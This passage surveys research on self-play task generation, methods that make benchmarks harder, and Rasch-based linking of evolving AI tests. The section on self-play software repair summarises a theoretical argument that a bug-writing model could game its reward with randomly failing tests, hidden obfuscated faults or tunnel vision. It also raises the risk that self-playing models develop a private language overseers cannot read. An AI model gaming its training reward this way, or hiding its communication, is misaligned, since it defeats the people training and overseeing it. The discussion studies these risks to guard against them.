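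Other successors keep more of R-Zero's training loop. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the writer human-written questions as examples and trains the solver on a mixture of human and generated questions. In Fan and colleagues' comparison, this method reached 49.9% with the 4B model and 55.1% with the 8B model, using about 2,300 human-labelled examples. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) replaces the trained writer with a frozen model that proposes changes to the tasks, and the current solver's results guide which changes to keep. The most useful tasks still change as the solver learns, but the frozen model has no outdated training to undo.

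### How a question writer can succeed without teaching anything

A better answer key would not solve every problem. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained a single model both to insert bugs into real software and to repair them. The system checks each repair by running tests, so it doesn't need a vote. If s is the share of repair attempts that succeed, typically out of eight, the reward for inserting a bug is

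- −1 if the bug fails a series of automatic checks
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

Harder bugs earn more, as long as at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the average reward for a valid bug works out as

1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸

This is highest when p is about 0.26, so the best bug for the bug writer is one that the solver repairs about a quarter of the time.

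Wei and colleagues argue that a capable enough writer could reach this ideal while teaching the solver nothing. It could write a test that passes at random 26% of the time, whether or not the repair works. If random tests were banned, the test could calculate its result from the text of the repaired code. The same repair would then always get the same result, but results would vary unpredictably from one repair to another. If the original software had to pass, the test could include an exception for it. If the writer could not change the tests, it could hide the random failure in the software and scramble the code until no solver could find it.

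In all these cases, the question writer keeps earning its highest reward while the solver cannot improve. R-Zero's ambiguous questions are a milder case, since the solver can at least learn which reading usually wins the vote.

A writer with less freedom could still develop what Wei and colleagues call tunnel vision, adjusting only one source of difficulty. For example, it could write longer and longer multiplications or chain together more familiar tasks. Suppose a solver passes each of several independent tasks 80% of the time. If it has to pass seven in a row, its success rate is 21%. When it improves to 90% per task, the writer can bring the success rate back to 21% by lengthening the chain to 15 tasks, without testing any new skill.

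This argument is theoretical. Wei and colleagues don't report a model that learned the random-failure trick, and they note that even a superintelligent writer might not find it if it didn't understand its own situation. Tunnel vision happens more easily. In a student project at Stanford, *CS224R Final Report*, a question writer settled on a single hard difficulty, and the solver reached only 40.5% accuracy, compared with 59.0% for a standard training method. A stronger reward for variety raised this to about 51%, the same as generating problems uniformly. Filling half of each batch with curated problems as well raised it to 58.3%, nearly matching the standard method.

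Wei and colleagues recommend basing the questions on large and varied real-world material, such as existing software or documents. They would also limit training so that the question writer stays close to its original instructions and never gets good enough at the game to exploit it. They advise against using self-play to improve a model's ordinary language without continued exposure to human language, because two models could develop an efficient private way of communicating that people would not understand.

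Their own system raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two tests of software repair, and did better than training on human-written bug descriptions. But adapting the difficulty contributed very little, since the results were almost as good when the researchers rewarded every valid bug equally, whatever its success rate. They suggest that the writer can't learn enough about what makes a bug hard from a single noisy number.

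The instructions mattered more. When told only to insert bugs, the model made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. It produced more useful bugs when told to remove large pieces of code or to undo changes from the project's history.

### Questions that only look new

R-Zero's repetition penalty compares only the wording of questions in the same batch. The question writer can therefore avoid the penalty by reusing questions from earlier rounds or restating a problem with different nouns. For example, one question might ask how many chickens and rabbits are on a farm if they have 35 heads and 94 legs in total, and another might ask how many cars and motorcycles are in a car park, given the total number of vehicles and wheels. The two questions share little wording but need the same pair of equations.

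Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, try to compare questions by the reasoning they require. A coding model translates each question into a short Python program with neutral variable names, and a second model turns the program into an embedding. The chickens and the cars should produce nearly the same program. R-Diverse stores the embeddings from all earlier rounds and penalises a new question by

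½ max(0, a − 0.5) + ½ max(0, b − 0.25)

where a is its similarity to the closest stored question and b is its average similarity to all of them. A question with a = 0.9 and b = 0.35 loses 0.25, which is half of the most it could earn for difficulty in this system. The first term discourages near-copies, and the second discourages questions from areas that the writer has already covered heavily. About 30% of the solver's training questions come from earlier rounds, to keep it from forgetting old skills.

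This should discourage at least one kind of narrow focus, since the same program can multiply two short numbers or two long ones. It might not discourage chains of tasks, because a longer chain needs a longer program.

R-Diverse kept improving after R-Zero had started to decline. These are average scores on seven maths benchmarks:

| Model | System | Before training | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
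|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | R-Zero | 42.6% | 49.1% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | R-Diverse | 42.6% | 50.7% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | R-Zero | 49.2% | 54.7% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | R-Diverse | 49.2% | 55.4% | 56.5% |

By the fifth round, R-Zero's 4B solver had lost nearly all its gains. Removing R-Diverse's memory of past questions lowered its score by 3.0 points, and going back to comparing questions by their wording lowered it by 2.1.

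Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare each new question with its three closest predecessors. The share it labeled duplicates rose from 71% to 84% in R-Zero and fell from 59% to 53% in R-Diverse. These percentages are probably too high, because they instructed GPT-4o to answer "duplicate" when in doubt and to count any two problems that use the same technique, such as the quadratic formula, as duplicates. The difference between the systems is more informative than the percentages themselves.

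### DéjàQ's archive of word problems

*DÉJÀQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) keeps its problems varied by storing them in an archive. The archive starts with school word problems, sorted into cells by setting, such as the environment, science or personal life. A new problem replaces the one in its cell if it scores higher, which is a standard form of quality-diversity search.

The score is p(1 − p), where p is the share of the solver's attempts that match the stored answer. It peaks at 0.25 when the solver succeeds half the time, falls to 0.16 at a success rate of 20% or 80%, and is zero if the solver always passes or always fails. The solver trains on problems from the archive, with a preference for high-scoring and recent ones. The same model also rewrites problems to make new ones.

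It can change a problem in three ways, which Röpke and colleagues illustrate with one about fog:

| Version | Problem, in brief | Stored answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Fog covers 9 miles of a city every 256 minutes. How long does it take to cover 72 miles? | 2,048 minutes |
| New setting | Artificial fog crosses an experimental field at the same rate, in kilometres. | 2,048 minutes |
| Distractor | An extra sentence describes the fog creeping over the rooftops. | 2,048 minutes |
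| New mathematics | The fog starts faster and slows uniformly to half its initial speed. | 384 minutes |

Changing a problem's setting or adding a distractor leaves the original answer correct, as long as the model rewrites the problem faithfully. This protects much of the archive from the decline in accuracy that affected R-Zero's answer keys. But when the model changes the mathematics, it also has to work out a new answer.

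The last problem in the table is ambiguous. The fog starts at 64 miles per 256 minutes, and it takes 384 minutes if its speed falls evenly over time, but about 399 minutes if its speed falls evenly over distance. Röpke and colleagues expect malformed problems to get low scores and drop out of the archive, which is reasonable if hardly any attempts match the stored answer. But if half the attempts assume one reading and half the other, p is 0.5 and the problem gets the highest possible score.

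To limit such errors, DéjàQ is more likely to choose parent tasks that it has not changed many times, regularly puts original problems back into some cells, and rejects rewrites that barely differ from their parents. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the full system outperformed both ordinary reinforcement learning and a version that chose suitable existing problems without rewriting any.

However, the archive's variety is mostly superficial. DéjàQ stores the original fog problem and its scientific version in different cells, though R-Diverse would probably translate both into the same program. Practice with many settings may help a solver ignore irrelevant details, but a full archive could still contain only a few distinct calculations.

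### Testing a fixed solver on later questions

When the question writer aims for questions that the solver answers correctly 50% of the time, the solver's success rate hardly changes between rounds. In R-Diverse, the solver in each round from the first to the fifth correctly answered between 47% and 51% of the questions written for it. Testing one fixed solver on the questions from every round better shows how the difficulty changed.

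R-Zero's first-round solver dropped from 59.0% accuracy on the first question set to 47.0% on the third, and R-Diverse's dropped from 55.0% on the first to 41.0% on the fifth. Neither solver changed between sets, so the drops must come from the questions or their answer keys. The question writers were doing more than repeating questions of the same difficulty.

But the test can't show that the later questions demand more mathematical skill. Suppose a solver answers 60% of valid questions correctly and never matches the answer key on broken ones. If the share of broken questions rises from 5% to 25%, its accuracy falls from 57% to 45%. That matches the 12-point drop in R-Zero, even though the valid questions got no harder. Longer calculations or unfamiliar wording could also lower the score.

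Broken questions are a real possibility here. Li and colleagues print several series of questions from successive rounds to show how they become more sophisticated. At least three of them have no answer:

| Round | Question, in brief | Why it has no answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the smallest n for which n² has twice as many divisors as n? | A square always has an odd number of divisors, and twice any number is even. |
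| 3 | Call a sequence of positive whole numbers harmonic if k times its kth term is always a square. What is the shortest length for which the number of harmonic sequences is a multiple of 100? | The first term can be any square, so there are infinitely many harmonic sequences of every length. |
| 5 | Let φ(n) be the number of whole numbers up to n that share no factor with n except 1. Find the smallest n for which φ(n) leaves a prime remainder when divided by each divisor of n, and for which φ(n) is also a multiple of the number of divisors. | Every n has 1 as a divisor, and dividing by 1 leaves a remainder of 0, which is not prime. |

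The round 5 question looks much more advanced than the one from round 1, but both are impossible. A majority vote would still give each an answer key if enough of the solver's attempts agreed on a number. R-Diverse's fixed-solver test used GPT-4o's answers as the key instead. If GPT-4o gave a number for an impossible question, the test would mark a solver wrong for correctly replying that no such n exists.

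## BenchEvolver and HARDEN, which make existing benchmarks harder

R-Zero's question writer invents problems from scratch, so nobody has checked the answers. Several systems from 2026 instead start with established benchmarks, where people have checked the answers but the best models now solve nearly all the problems. These systems alter the problems until current models fail again, and they differ mainly in which part of a problem they keep fixed.

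*BenchEvolver* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) starts from a working solution to a programming problem, changes the solution, and then writes a new problem that the changed solution solves. *HARDEN* (Kumaran, Singhal et al., 2026) edits the text that accompanies a question but keeps the correct answer the same.

### Changing the solution first

Most of BenchEvolver's starting problems come from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. To solve one, a model must write a program that reads an input and prints the right output. The best models solve over 99% of the newest easy problems and over 90% of the problems overall.

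A task writer that asks directly for a harder problem, as AC/DC's does, may get only a longer statement or a fussier output format. It also has to work out the correct answers afterwards. BenchEvolver works in the opposite order:

1. A language model rewrites the parent problem's solution into a program that does something harder. The new program must need a different algorithm, so that the old approach no longer works.
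2. The model writes a problem statement that fits the new program.
3. The model writes a generator for test inputs, from small to very large. BenchEvolver runs the new solution on these inputs and stores its outputs as the answer key.

Starting from the solution also lets a model write problems that it can't reliably solve, just as multiplying two large primes is an easy way to produce a number that is hard to factor.

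One of the parent problems, Copy Arrays, gives a list of numbers and a permitted range for each position. The task is to count the copies of the list that fit these ranges and whose neighbouring numbers differ by the same amounts as in the original. Every such copy is the original with some constant d added to each number, so a program only has to count the values of d that keep every number in its range.

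BenchEvolver replaced subtraction with XOR, an operation that compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ. For example, 1 is 01 and 2 is 10, so 1 XOR 2 is 11, which is 3. In the new problem, XOR-Linked Sequence, neighbouring numbers in the copy must have the same XOR as in the original. The first number of the copy, x, then determines all the others. Here are both problems for the list 1, 2, 3, 4:

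| Position | Permitted range | Values of d that fit (Copy Arrays) | Values of x that fit (XOR-Linked Sequence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 2 to 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 3 | 3 to 4 | 0, 1 | 1, 6 |
| 4 | 4 to 5 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| All four | | 0, 1 (two copies) | 1 (one copy) |

The values of d at each position always form an unbroken run, so the old program can store only the two ends. The values of x can have gaps, as the third row shows. With 100,000 positions and numbers up to a billion, trying every x would take too long. A fast program has to work through the binary digits, using the fact that numbers with the same leading digits still share leading digits after XOR with the same value. The target models solved Copy Arrays in all eight attempts and XOR-Linked Sequence in four out of eight.

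### Checks and memory

The answer key always matches the new solution, but the problem statement might describe a different problem. So BenchEvolver has a model write a second program from the statement alone, using brute force, which tries every possibility and is slow but simple. A model also works out the answers to the public examples from the statement, without seeing either program. If both programs and these answers agree, the problem passes. If not, BenchEvolver tries to repair whichever part seems wrong, and discards the problem if three repairs don't fix it.

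The brute-force program also runs on the hidden tests, but it times out on large inputs, so an error that appears only on those inputs could go undetected. A misunderstanding that affects all three checks could also go undetected.

Next, BenchEvolver measures the new problem's difficulty. Each target model tries to solve it four times, and an attempt succeeds only if the program passes every hidden test. BenchEvolver converts the average pass rate into a difficulty level. It accepts the problem if this level is higher than the original's and no lower than the parent's, and if a language model does not judge the problem artificial or a near-copy. The accepted problem then becomes the next parent.

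BenchEvolver keeps two kinds of memory. For each original problem, it records which changes worked, why others failed and what mistakes the target models made, and it gives the task writer a summary before the next attempt. It also keeps a list of algorithmic ideas that have worked on any problem, and a new problem that reuses one must produce a larger increase in difficulty.

This memory lets changes build on one another. In one series, the original task was to find the largest value that appears only once in a list. The second version applied the same task to any given stretch of the list, and the third applied it to the path between two points in a branching network.

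### How often it worked

Wu and colleagues tested BenchEvolver on 65 LiveCodeBench problems, with GPT-5.4-mini as the task writer. They compared it with a version without memory and with a baseline that writes the new problem first. The table shows how many original problems led to at least one accepted harder version. Claude Opus 4.7 later judged whether the accepted problems were valid.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Judged valid |
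|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem first | 12 of 22 | 11 of 23 | 6 of 20 | 79.3% |
| Solution first, no memory | 13 of 22 | 15 of 23 | 9 of 20 | 86.2% |
| BenchEvolver | 17 of 22 | 16 of 23 | 12 of 20 | 97.7% |

BenchEvolver succeeded with 45 of the 65 problems, compared with 29 for the baseline, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Without memory, BenchEvolver succeeded with 37, so the improvement from adding memory was smaller and could be due to chance. All three methods had the most trouble with hard problems. The comparison covers yield and validity but not pass rates, so it doesn't show whether BenchEvolver's accepted problems were harder than the baseline's.

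The choice of task writer also mattered on the hard problems, where Gemini-3-Flash succeeded with 16 of 20 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with only 7. These runs used two lightweight target models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash. In a smaller run against two frontier models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, BenchEvolver succeeded with 8 of 10 easy problems, 9 of 10 medium ones and 6 of 10 hard ones.

BenchEvolver also modified problems from SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark. It turned a problem about simulating a pendulum into one about estimating a system's unknown starting state and parameters from a few observations. Brute force doesn't suit such problems, so a model checks each one by trying to solve it from the statement alone. The problem is accepted if the best of three solutions passes at least half the tests. This is much weaker than a brute-force check, because the other half of the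 tests might depend on something the statement leaves out.

### LiveCodeBench-Plus

In a larger run, Wu and colleagues made 35 new problems from medium LiveCodeBench problems and 55 from hard ones. They used the lightweight tier as targets for the medium problems and the frontier tier for the hard ones, then tested eight models on the results. These are the pass rates on the originals and on the evolved versions, along with scores on the final benchmark:

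| Model | Target tier | Medium, original | Medium, evolved | Hard, original | Hard, evolved | LiveCodeBench-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | lightweight | 95.7% | 59.3% | 79.7% | 21.7% | 29.6% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | lightweight | 88.0% | 67.1% | 82.0% | 43.2% | 40.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | frontier | 98.9% | 74.3% | 94.8% | 49.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | frontier | 100.0% | 78.6% | 96.5% | 56.8% | 59.1% |
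| GPT-5.5 | neither | 100.0% | 80.0% | 97.1% | 62.3% | 62.6% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | neither | 95.7% | 73.6% | 87.8% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | neither | 97.8% | 67.1% | 74.4% | 58.6% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | neither | 95.7% | 57.1% | 83.7% | 23.2% | 27.5% |

The target models' scores were bound to drop, because BenchEvolver started from problems they solved reliably and kept versions they failed. But the difficulty wasn't specific to the models used in the search. The evolved hard problems lowered scores by an average of 37 points for the four models in neither tier, compared with 42 for the two frontier targets.

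To make LiveCodeBench-Plus, the researchers had people review every evolved problem for correctness and quality. They also removed problems with a pass rate below 5% or above 75% across the eight models. That left 64 evolved problems, and they added 27 difficult originals for a total of 91.

They describe the result as clearly separating strong models. It separates the best from the worst, but the top five score within about 15 points of one another on only 91 problems. Akhtar and colleagues' formula gives a saturation index of about 0.64, close to the 0.7 they count as high.

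Two of the eight models also wrote the evolved problems. Gemini-3-Flash wrote the medium ones and Gemini-3.1-Pro the hard ones. They might find their own wording and the algorithms they tend to use easier than other models do. But they were also target models, so BenchEvolver kept problems that they tended to fail. These biases work in opposite directions, and the scores can't show which is larger.

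Wu and colleagues left Claude models out of the target tiers, partly because the search might exploit weaknesses peculiar to Claude. The same could happen with GPT and Gemini models. Qwen-3.7-Max, which was in neither tier, had the lowest score on the hard originals and the second highest on their evolved versions. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also in neither tier, had the largest drop in score.

Human judgements provide better evidence that the problems are hard. Six competitive programming experts reviewed original and evolved problems without knowing which were which. On the rating scale of the contest site Codeforces, the median difficulty was 1125 for the original problems and 2100 for the evolved ones. The experts also found the evolved problems slightly clearer, so confusing statements probably don't explain the models' failures. The number of algorithm types rose from 19 to 30, but partly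 because the experts reviewed 207 evolved problems from only 72 originals.

### Training on the evolved problems

The researchers also tested whether a model could improve by training on problems it had written itself. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, evolve LiveCodeBench problems that it had solved in five out of five attempts. This produced 586 harder problems that it sometimes solved. They then trained copies of the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding programs that passed all the tests:

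| Training problems | LiveCodeBench, hard (80 problems) | LiveCodeBench-Pro, easy (96) | Evolved medium problems (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 64.6% | 30.5% |
| 880 originals | 45.1% | 70.8% | 33.7% |
| 586 evolved | 47.6% | 71.8% | 38.2% |
| Both | 48.7% | 72.9% | 37.3% |

The evolved problems helped on all three tests, but only slightly. On the 80 hard problems, the 3.6-point lead from training on both sets is about three problems. Each figure averages two training runs and comes from the point in training with the best test score, which makes all the trained models look somewhat better than they would on a fresh test.

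The evolved medium problems came from Gemini-3-Flash, so the gain on them can't come from practice on gpt-oss-20b's own test questions. The experiment covered only one round, and the improved model did not go on to write harder problems, so the experiment can't show whether the process would keep working.

### HARDEN keeps the answer fixed

HARDEN never needs a new answer key. Given a question with a correct answer y, it edits the accompanying text to produce a new input x′ and tries to minimise

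s(x′) = (1/T) Σ Grade(ŷₜ, y)

This is the model's average score over T answers, ŷ₁ to ŷ_T, with T set to 10. An edit must also meet four conditions:

- The input still contains the evidence needed for the correct answer.
- The input is realistic for its field.
- The input has the right format and runs in the original benchmark.
- The model gets at least one of the ten answers right.

Claude Opus 4.8 makes the edits and checks the first two conditions, taking a majority vote of three judgements on each. The last condition is meant to exclude tasks that have become impossible, but it excludes few of them when there are only three possible answers, because a model guessing at random would get at least one of ten right 98% of the time.

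Before the search, Opus studies the benchmark and lists eight to eleven ways to make its inputs harder. For financial reports, these include abbreviating the labels in a table, adding similar rows and moving a fact into a footnote. HARDEN then runs for four generations. In each generation, it makes 11 edited versions of each question and builds on the version with the lowest score. It more often uses the kinds of edit that have already worked. If no version lowers the score, it keeps the original question.

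In one example, models had to decide whether a confidentiality agreement required the recipient to destroy or return information when the agreement ended. The agreement didn't mention this. HARDEN added the companies' addresses and formal opening clauses beginning with "WITNESSETH". The correct answer stayed the same, but the largest model's score fell from ten out of ten to three.

Kumaran and colleagues tested HARDEN on 200 questions from each of three benchmarks. FinQA asks for calculations based on financial reports. PubMedQA asks whether a medical abstract supports a conclusion, and ContractNLI asks whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. The models were three sizes of Qwen3.5, with 35, 122 and 397 billion parameters, and the baseline made a single edit with the same checks:

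| Benchmark | Model size | Original | Single edit | HARDEN | Questions made harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | 35B | 71.6% | 69.8% | 49.4% | 126 |
| FinQA | 122B | 72.4% | 71.1% | 59.6% | 101 |
| FinQA | 397B | 73.8% | 72.7% | 60.5% | 61 |
| PubMedQA | 35B | 76.1% | 80.2% | 50.4% | 121 |
| PubMedQA | 122B | 77.7% | 80.7% | 33.5% | 142 |
| PubMedQA | 397B | 76.8% | 81.5% | 37.9% | 122 |
| ContractNLI | 35B | 70.5% | 70.5% | 53.8% | 95 |
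| ContractNLI | 122B | 72.9% | 72.0% | 54.3% | 124 |
| ContractNLI | 397B | 71.4% | 71.5% | 60.0% | 62 |

HARDEN lowered accuracy by 22.7 points on average, while single edits had little effect or made the questions easier. The largest drop from the original questions was 44.2 points. The paper also reports a drop of up to 49.9 points, but that compares HARDEN with a single-edit method with web access, which had raised accuracy on PubMedQA from 77.7% to 83.4%.

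Part of the drop may be due to chance, because HARDEN makes up to 44 versions of each question and keeps the one with the lowest score. If the edits had no effect and the model had a 75% chance of answering any version correctly, the lowest of 44 scores would still be four out of ten or worse more than half the time. The reported accuracies also seem to be based on the answers used in the search, rather than a fresh test of the chosen versions.

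Chance can't explain the largest effects, though. Among the PubMedQA questions that HARDEN made harder for the 397B model, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 30.7%. But the single-edit baseline edited each question only once, without using the model's score. A fairer baseline would make 44 separate edits and keep the best. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much HARDEN gains by building on earlier edits.

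### Does HARDEN still work on stronger models?

The average drop was 21.5 points for the smallest model, 25.2 for the middle one and 21.2 for the largest. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the method keeps working as models grow, but that conclusion depends heavily on the PubMedQA results. On FinQA, HARDEN made half as many questions harder for the largest model as for the smallest.

The larger models were also hardly better at the original questions, with all three sizes scoring within about two and a half points of one another on every benchmark. The results therefore show that HARDEN works on bigger models, but give little evidence of whether it works on models that are much better at the task. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which might have helped them ignore irrelevant text.

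HARDEN's scores can't be used to compare the three models, because each was tested on questions edited specifically to make it fail. On PubMedQA the smallest model scores highest after the edits, but it might score lower than the other models on the questions edited for them. The researchers have not yet measured whether a question made harder for one model is also harder for another.

### Checking the edits against human judgement

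HARDEN is useful only if its edits leave the answer unchanged, and the evidence that they do is mixed. In one study, people who work in finance or healthcare judged 40 edits. The automatic check had rejected 20 of these for no longer supporting the answer. By majority vote, the participants accepted 39 of the 40, including 19 of the 20 rejected ones, so either the check is too strict or the participants missed errors.

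A second study suggests that the check can find errors. At least two of the researchers labelled a separate set of FinQA edits and agreed on 21 of them. The check matched 18 of these labels. It wrongly rejected one of the four valid edits and accepted two of the 17 invalid ones, including one that had shifted a time period in a financial table. Even a small error rate matters, because a search for low scores will tend to keep the invalid edits that the check accepts.

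The realism check agreed with people on 85% of PubMedQA cases but only 52% of FinQA cases. On FinQA it rejected all 20 cases written by the old model GPT-3.5, while people accepted 12 of them. People also accepted 12 of the 20 genuine cases, so they may not have been able to tell them apart from the generated ones.

### Fixing the tool sequence, or changing the generator

A system can also make tests of AI agents harder while keeping the sequence of tools an agent must use fixed. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) extends τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which agents help simulated customers with tasks such as searching for flights and changing orders. The system first generates plausible tool sequences and selects a varied set. It then writes a task around each sequence and makes the task harder without changing the sequence, for example by making the customer vague or adding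 a suitable flight with no free seats. With GPT-5.2 playing the customer, Gemini-3-Flash's success rate fell from 82–94% across the three domains to 55–61%. The tasks also covered many more combinations of tools. In the airline domain, the number of different three-tool combinations rose from 24 to 333, partly because the average sequence was four times as long.

In *MetaBench-Harness*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the generator change as well. After each round, a language model uses the results to rewrite the instructions for creating, checking and scoring tasks, aiming for tasks that are hard but still separate two test models. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 90.0% on 30 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, but only 32.2% on the tasks evolved from them. When the instructions stayed fixed, it scored 81.7%. However, Claude Opus 5 judged only 70% of the final tasks sound in all respects.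 Some of the difficulty also comes from the answer format, since 91% of the evolved coding tasks and 70% of the mathematics tasks have stricter output rules than the originals.

The four systems therefore fix different things:

| System | What it holds fixed | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| BenchEvolver | The new solution, once written | The problem statement and tests around it |
| HARDEN | The correct answer | The text that accompanies the question |
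| TASTE | The sequence of tools | The customer's behaviour and the database |
| MetaBench-Harness | The original problems it starts from | The tasks and the instructions for generating them |

HARDEN keeps each question's original answer, which lets it reuse a trusted answer key but limits the kinds of difficulty it can add. For example, it can hide the relevant figures for a FinQA question in a confusing table, but the calculation stays the same. BenchEvolver can require a new algorithm, but it must create and check a new answer key every time. TASTE can add steps when it designs a task, but after that it can only make the same steps harder to find or carry out.

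MetaBench-Harness has the most freedom, and its tasks can end up testing a different skill. In one series, the original task was to construct a list of numbers that satisfies an equation. By the fifth round, the task was to find a flaw in a program that checks such lists and write a wrong answer that the program would accept.

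## Comparing scores when the test keeps changing

R-Diverse's solver kept scoring about 50% on new questions even as it improved. The score would also have stayed near 50% if the solver had got worse, because the question writer could have made the questions easier. A test that adapts this way can't show progress by itself.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

To recover the missing information, we need to separate how good the model is from how hard the tasks are. The *Rasch model*, which dates from 1960 and comes from educational testing, uses the same curve as Fan and colleagues' toy model of a solver, with an ability θ for each test-taker and a difficulty β for each task:

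chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

The units are called *logits*, and each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by about 2.7.

Suppose the tasks have an average difficulty of 0 in the first year and 1.5 in the second, and each year's model passes half of that year's tasks:

| | First-year tasks (difficulty 0) | Second-year tasks (difficulty 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| First-year model (ability 0) | 50% | 18% |
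| Second-year model (ability 1.5) | 82% | 50% |

The score is 50% in both years, but the second model would pass about 82% of the old tasks. (This assumes that the tasks in each year are about equally hard. If half the old tasks had a difficulty of −2 and half had a difficulty of 2, the second model would pass only 67% of them.)

The calculation works only if both years' difficulties are on a common scale, and the two scores of 50% can't establish one. They show only that each model's ability matches the difficulty of its own tasks, and they would be the same if neither ability nor difficulty had changed. To find the 1.5, someone has to fill in one of the table's other two cells by giving the new model some old tasks or the old model some new ones.

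### Two ways to link the years

The first way is to keep some anchor tasks in every version of the test. If the old model passes 50% of the anchors and the new one passes 82%, the gain in ability is the difference in their log odds:

ln(0.82 / 0.18) − ln(0.50 / 0.50) ≈ 1.5

With 100 anchors of known difficulty, the 95% range for the new model's ability runs from about 1.0 to 2.0, so a link needs many tasks. Anchors also saturate like any other fixed test. Once a model passes 98 of the 100, one more pass raises its estimated ability by 0.7. The people running the test then have to choose harder anchors and link each version to the one before. Errors accumulate along the chain. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.3, nine links have a combined standard error of 0.9.

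The second way is to run old models on the new tasks, as in R-Diverse's test with a fixed solver. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses shared test-takers to link different parts of a benchmark. Sharing test-takers is easier with language models than with people, who can rarely attempt every question. An old model also can't have memorised tasks written after its training ended. But if the new tasks are much harder, it will fail nearly all of them, and its maker may have withdrawn it by then.

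AC/DC's final test, in which every saved model attempts the whole global archive, links early and late models through both anchors and old models' results. When both links are available, comparing them can reveal errors. If the estimated gain is 1.5 from the anchors but 0.8 from the old model's results, at least one link is faulty.

### Adding new tasks to an old scale

In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) built a test that keeps its anchors and adds tasks only when a model is too strong or too weak for them. One part measures how well models follow instructions with constraints, such as a limit on length. They generated tasks by adding constraints to simple requests, and had nine reference models attempt each one 40 times. They kept the 183 tasks that at least one reference model passed between 20% and 80% of the time, and calculated each task's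 difficulty with the Rasch model.

A new model takes some of these anchors, whose difficulties stay fixed. If its ability seems to be outside the range of the reference models, a search program combines requests and constraints to find tasks that the new model passes about half the time. The reference models then attempt these tasks too, which places the tasks on the old scale. R-Zero also aims for 50%, but it doesn't use a second group of models to measure how hard the resulting tasks are.

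The scale was fairly stable. When the researchers recalculated the difficulties without one of the nine reference models, the typical task's difficulty changed by 0.12 logits, and no reference model's ability changed by more than 0.05.

Extending the scale was less reliable. On the anchors, Falcon-H1R-7B, a model from outside the reference group, had an estimated ability of 1.38, above the strongest reference model's 0.96. After the system added 49 usable new tasks, the estimate rose to 1.76. The increase is over 13 times the reported standard error of 0.028, which was calculated as if every task's difficulty were known exactly. If the old and new tasks measured the same ability, the estimate should not have risen so much.

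### What breaks the link

Anchors work only if they keep the same difficulty, and the most obvious threat is that they leak into training data. Suppose the old model passed half of 100 anchors, and a new model is no better but has memorised the answers to 30 of them. The new model passes those 30 and half of the other 70, for a total of 65%, which looks like a gain of 0.6 logits. If it then passes half of the new tasks, they will seem 0.6 logits harder than they are, and so will any later tasks linked to them.

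Small changes in individual anchors matter less. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) explains that if a method fits a single shift to all the anchors together, only their overall difficulty has to stay the same, so one anchor can become easier if another becomes harder. Leaks don't cancel out this way because they make every affected task easier.

An anchor can also be harder for one family of models than for another. Suppose a task has a difficulty of 0 for one company's models and 1 for another's, perhaps because of what each company trained on. Two models with the same ability of 0.5, one from each company, would then pass it 62% and 38% of the time. If a test keeps many anchors like this one, the first company's models will look better than they are.

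Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, measured how much this affects rankings. For five popular benchmarks, they kept the half of the questions whose relative difficulty varied least between five families of models, while preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty levels. They then looked at pairs of models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other on the full benchmark, and counted how many pairs changed order. For comparison, they did the same with random halves:

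| Benchmark | Pairs reversed on the selected half | Pairs reversed on a typical random half |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

The overall rankings hardly changed, and no family did consistently better on the selected questions. Close pairs within a family also changed order more often than on random halves, so differences between families explain only part of the effect. These halves were carefully balanced, but an evolving test may replace most of its tasks without balancing them, so a one-point lead on such a test means very little.

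A deeper problem is that models have more than one ability. Suppose the old tasks are mostly mathematics, the new ones are mostly coding, and a new model has improved only at coding. The mathematical anchors will show no progress, and the coding tasks will look easy because the model passes them. Better anchors can't fix this, because no single number can describe how the model changed. Something similar may have happened in AC/DC, whose developers suspect that its early tasks were mostly mathematics.

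### Epoch's index

Some researchers use a single number anyway and check how well it works. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which puts models and whole benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They extend the Rasch formula with a slope α for each benchmark:

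score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

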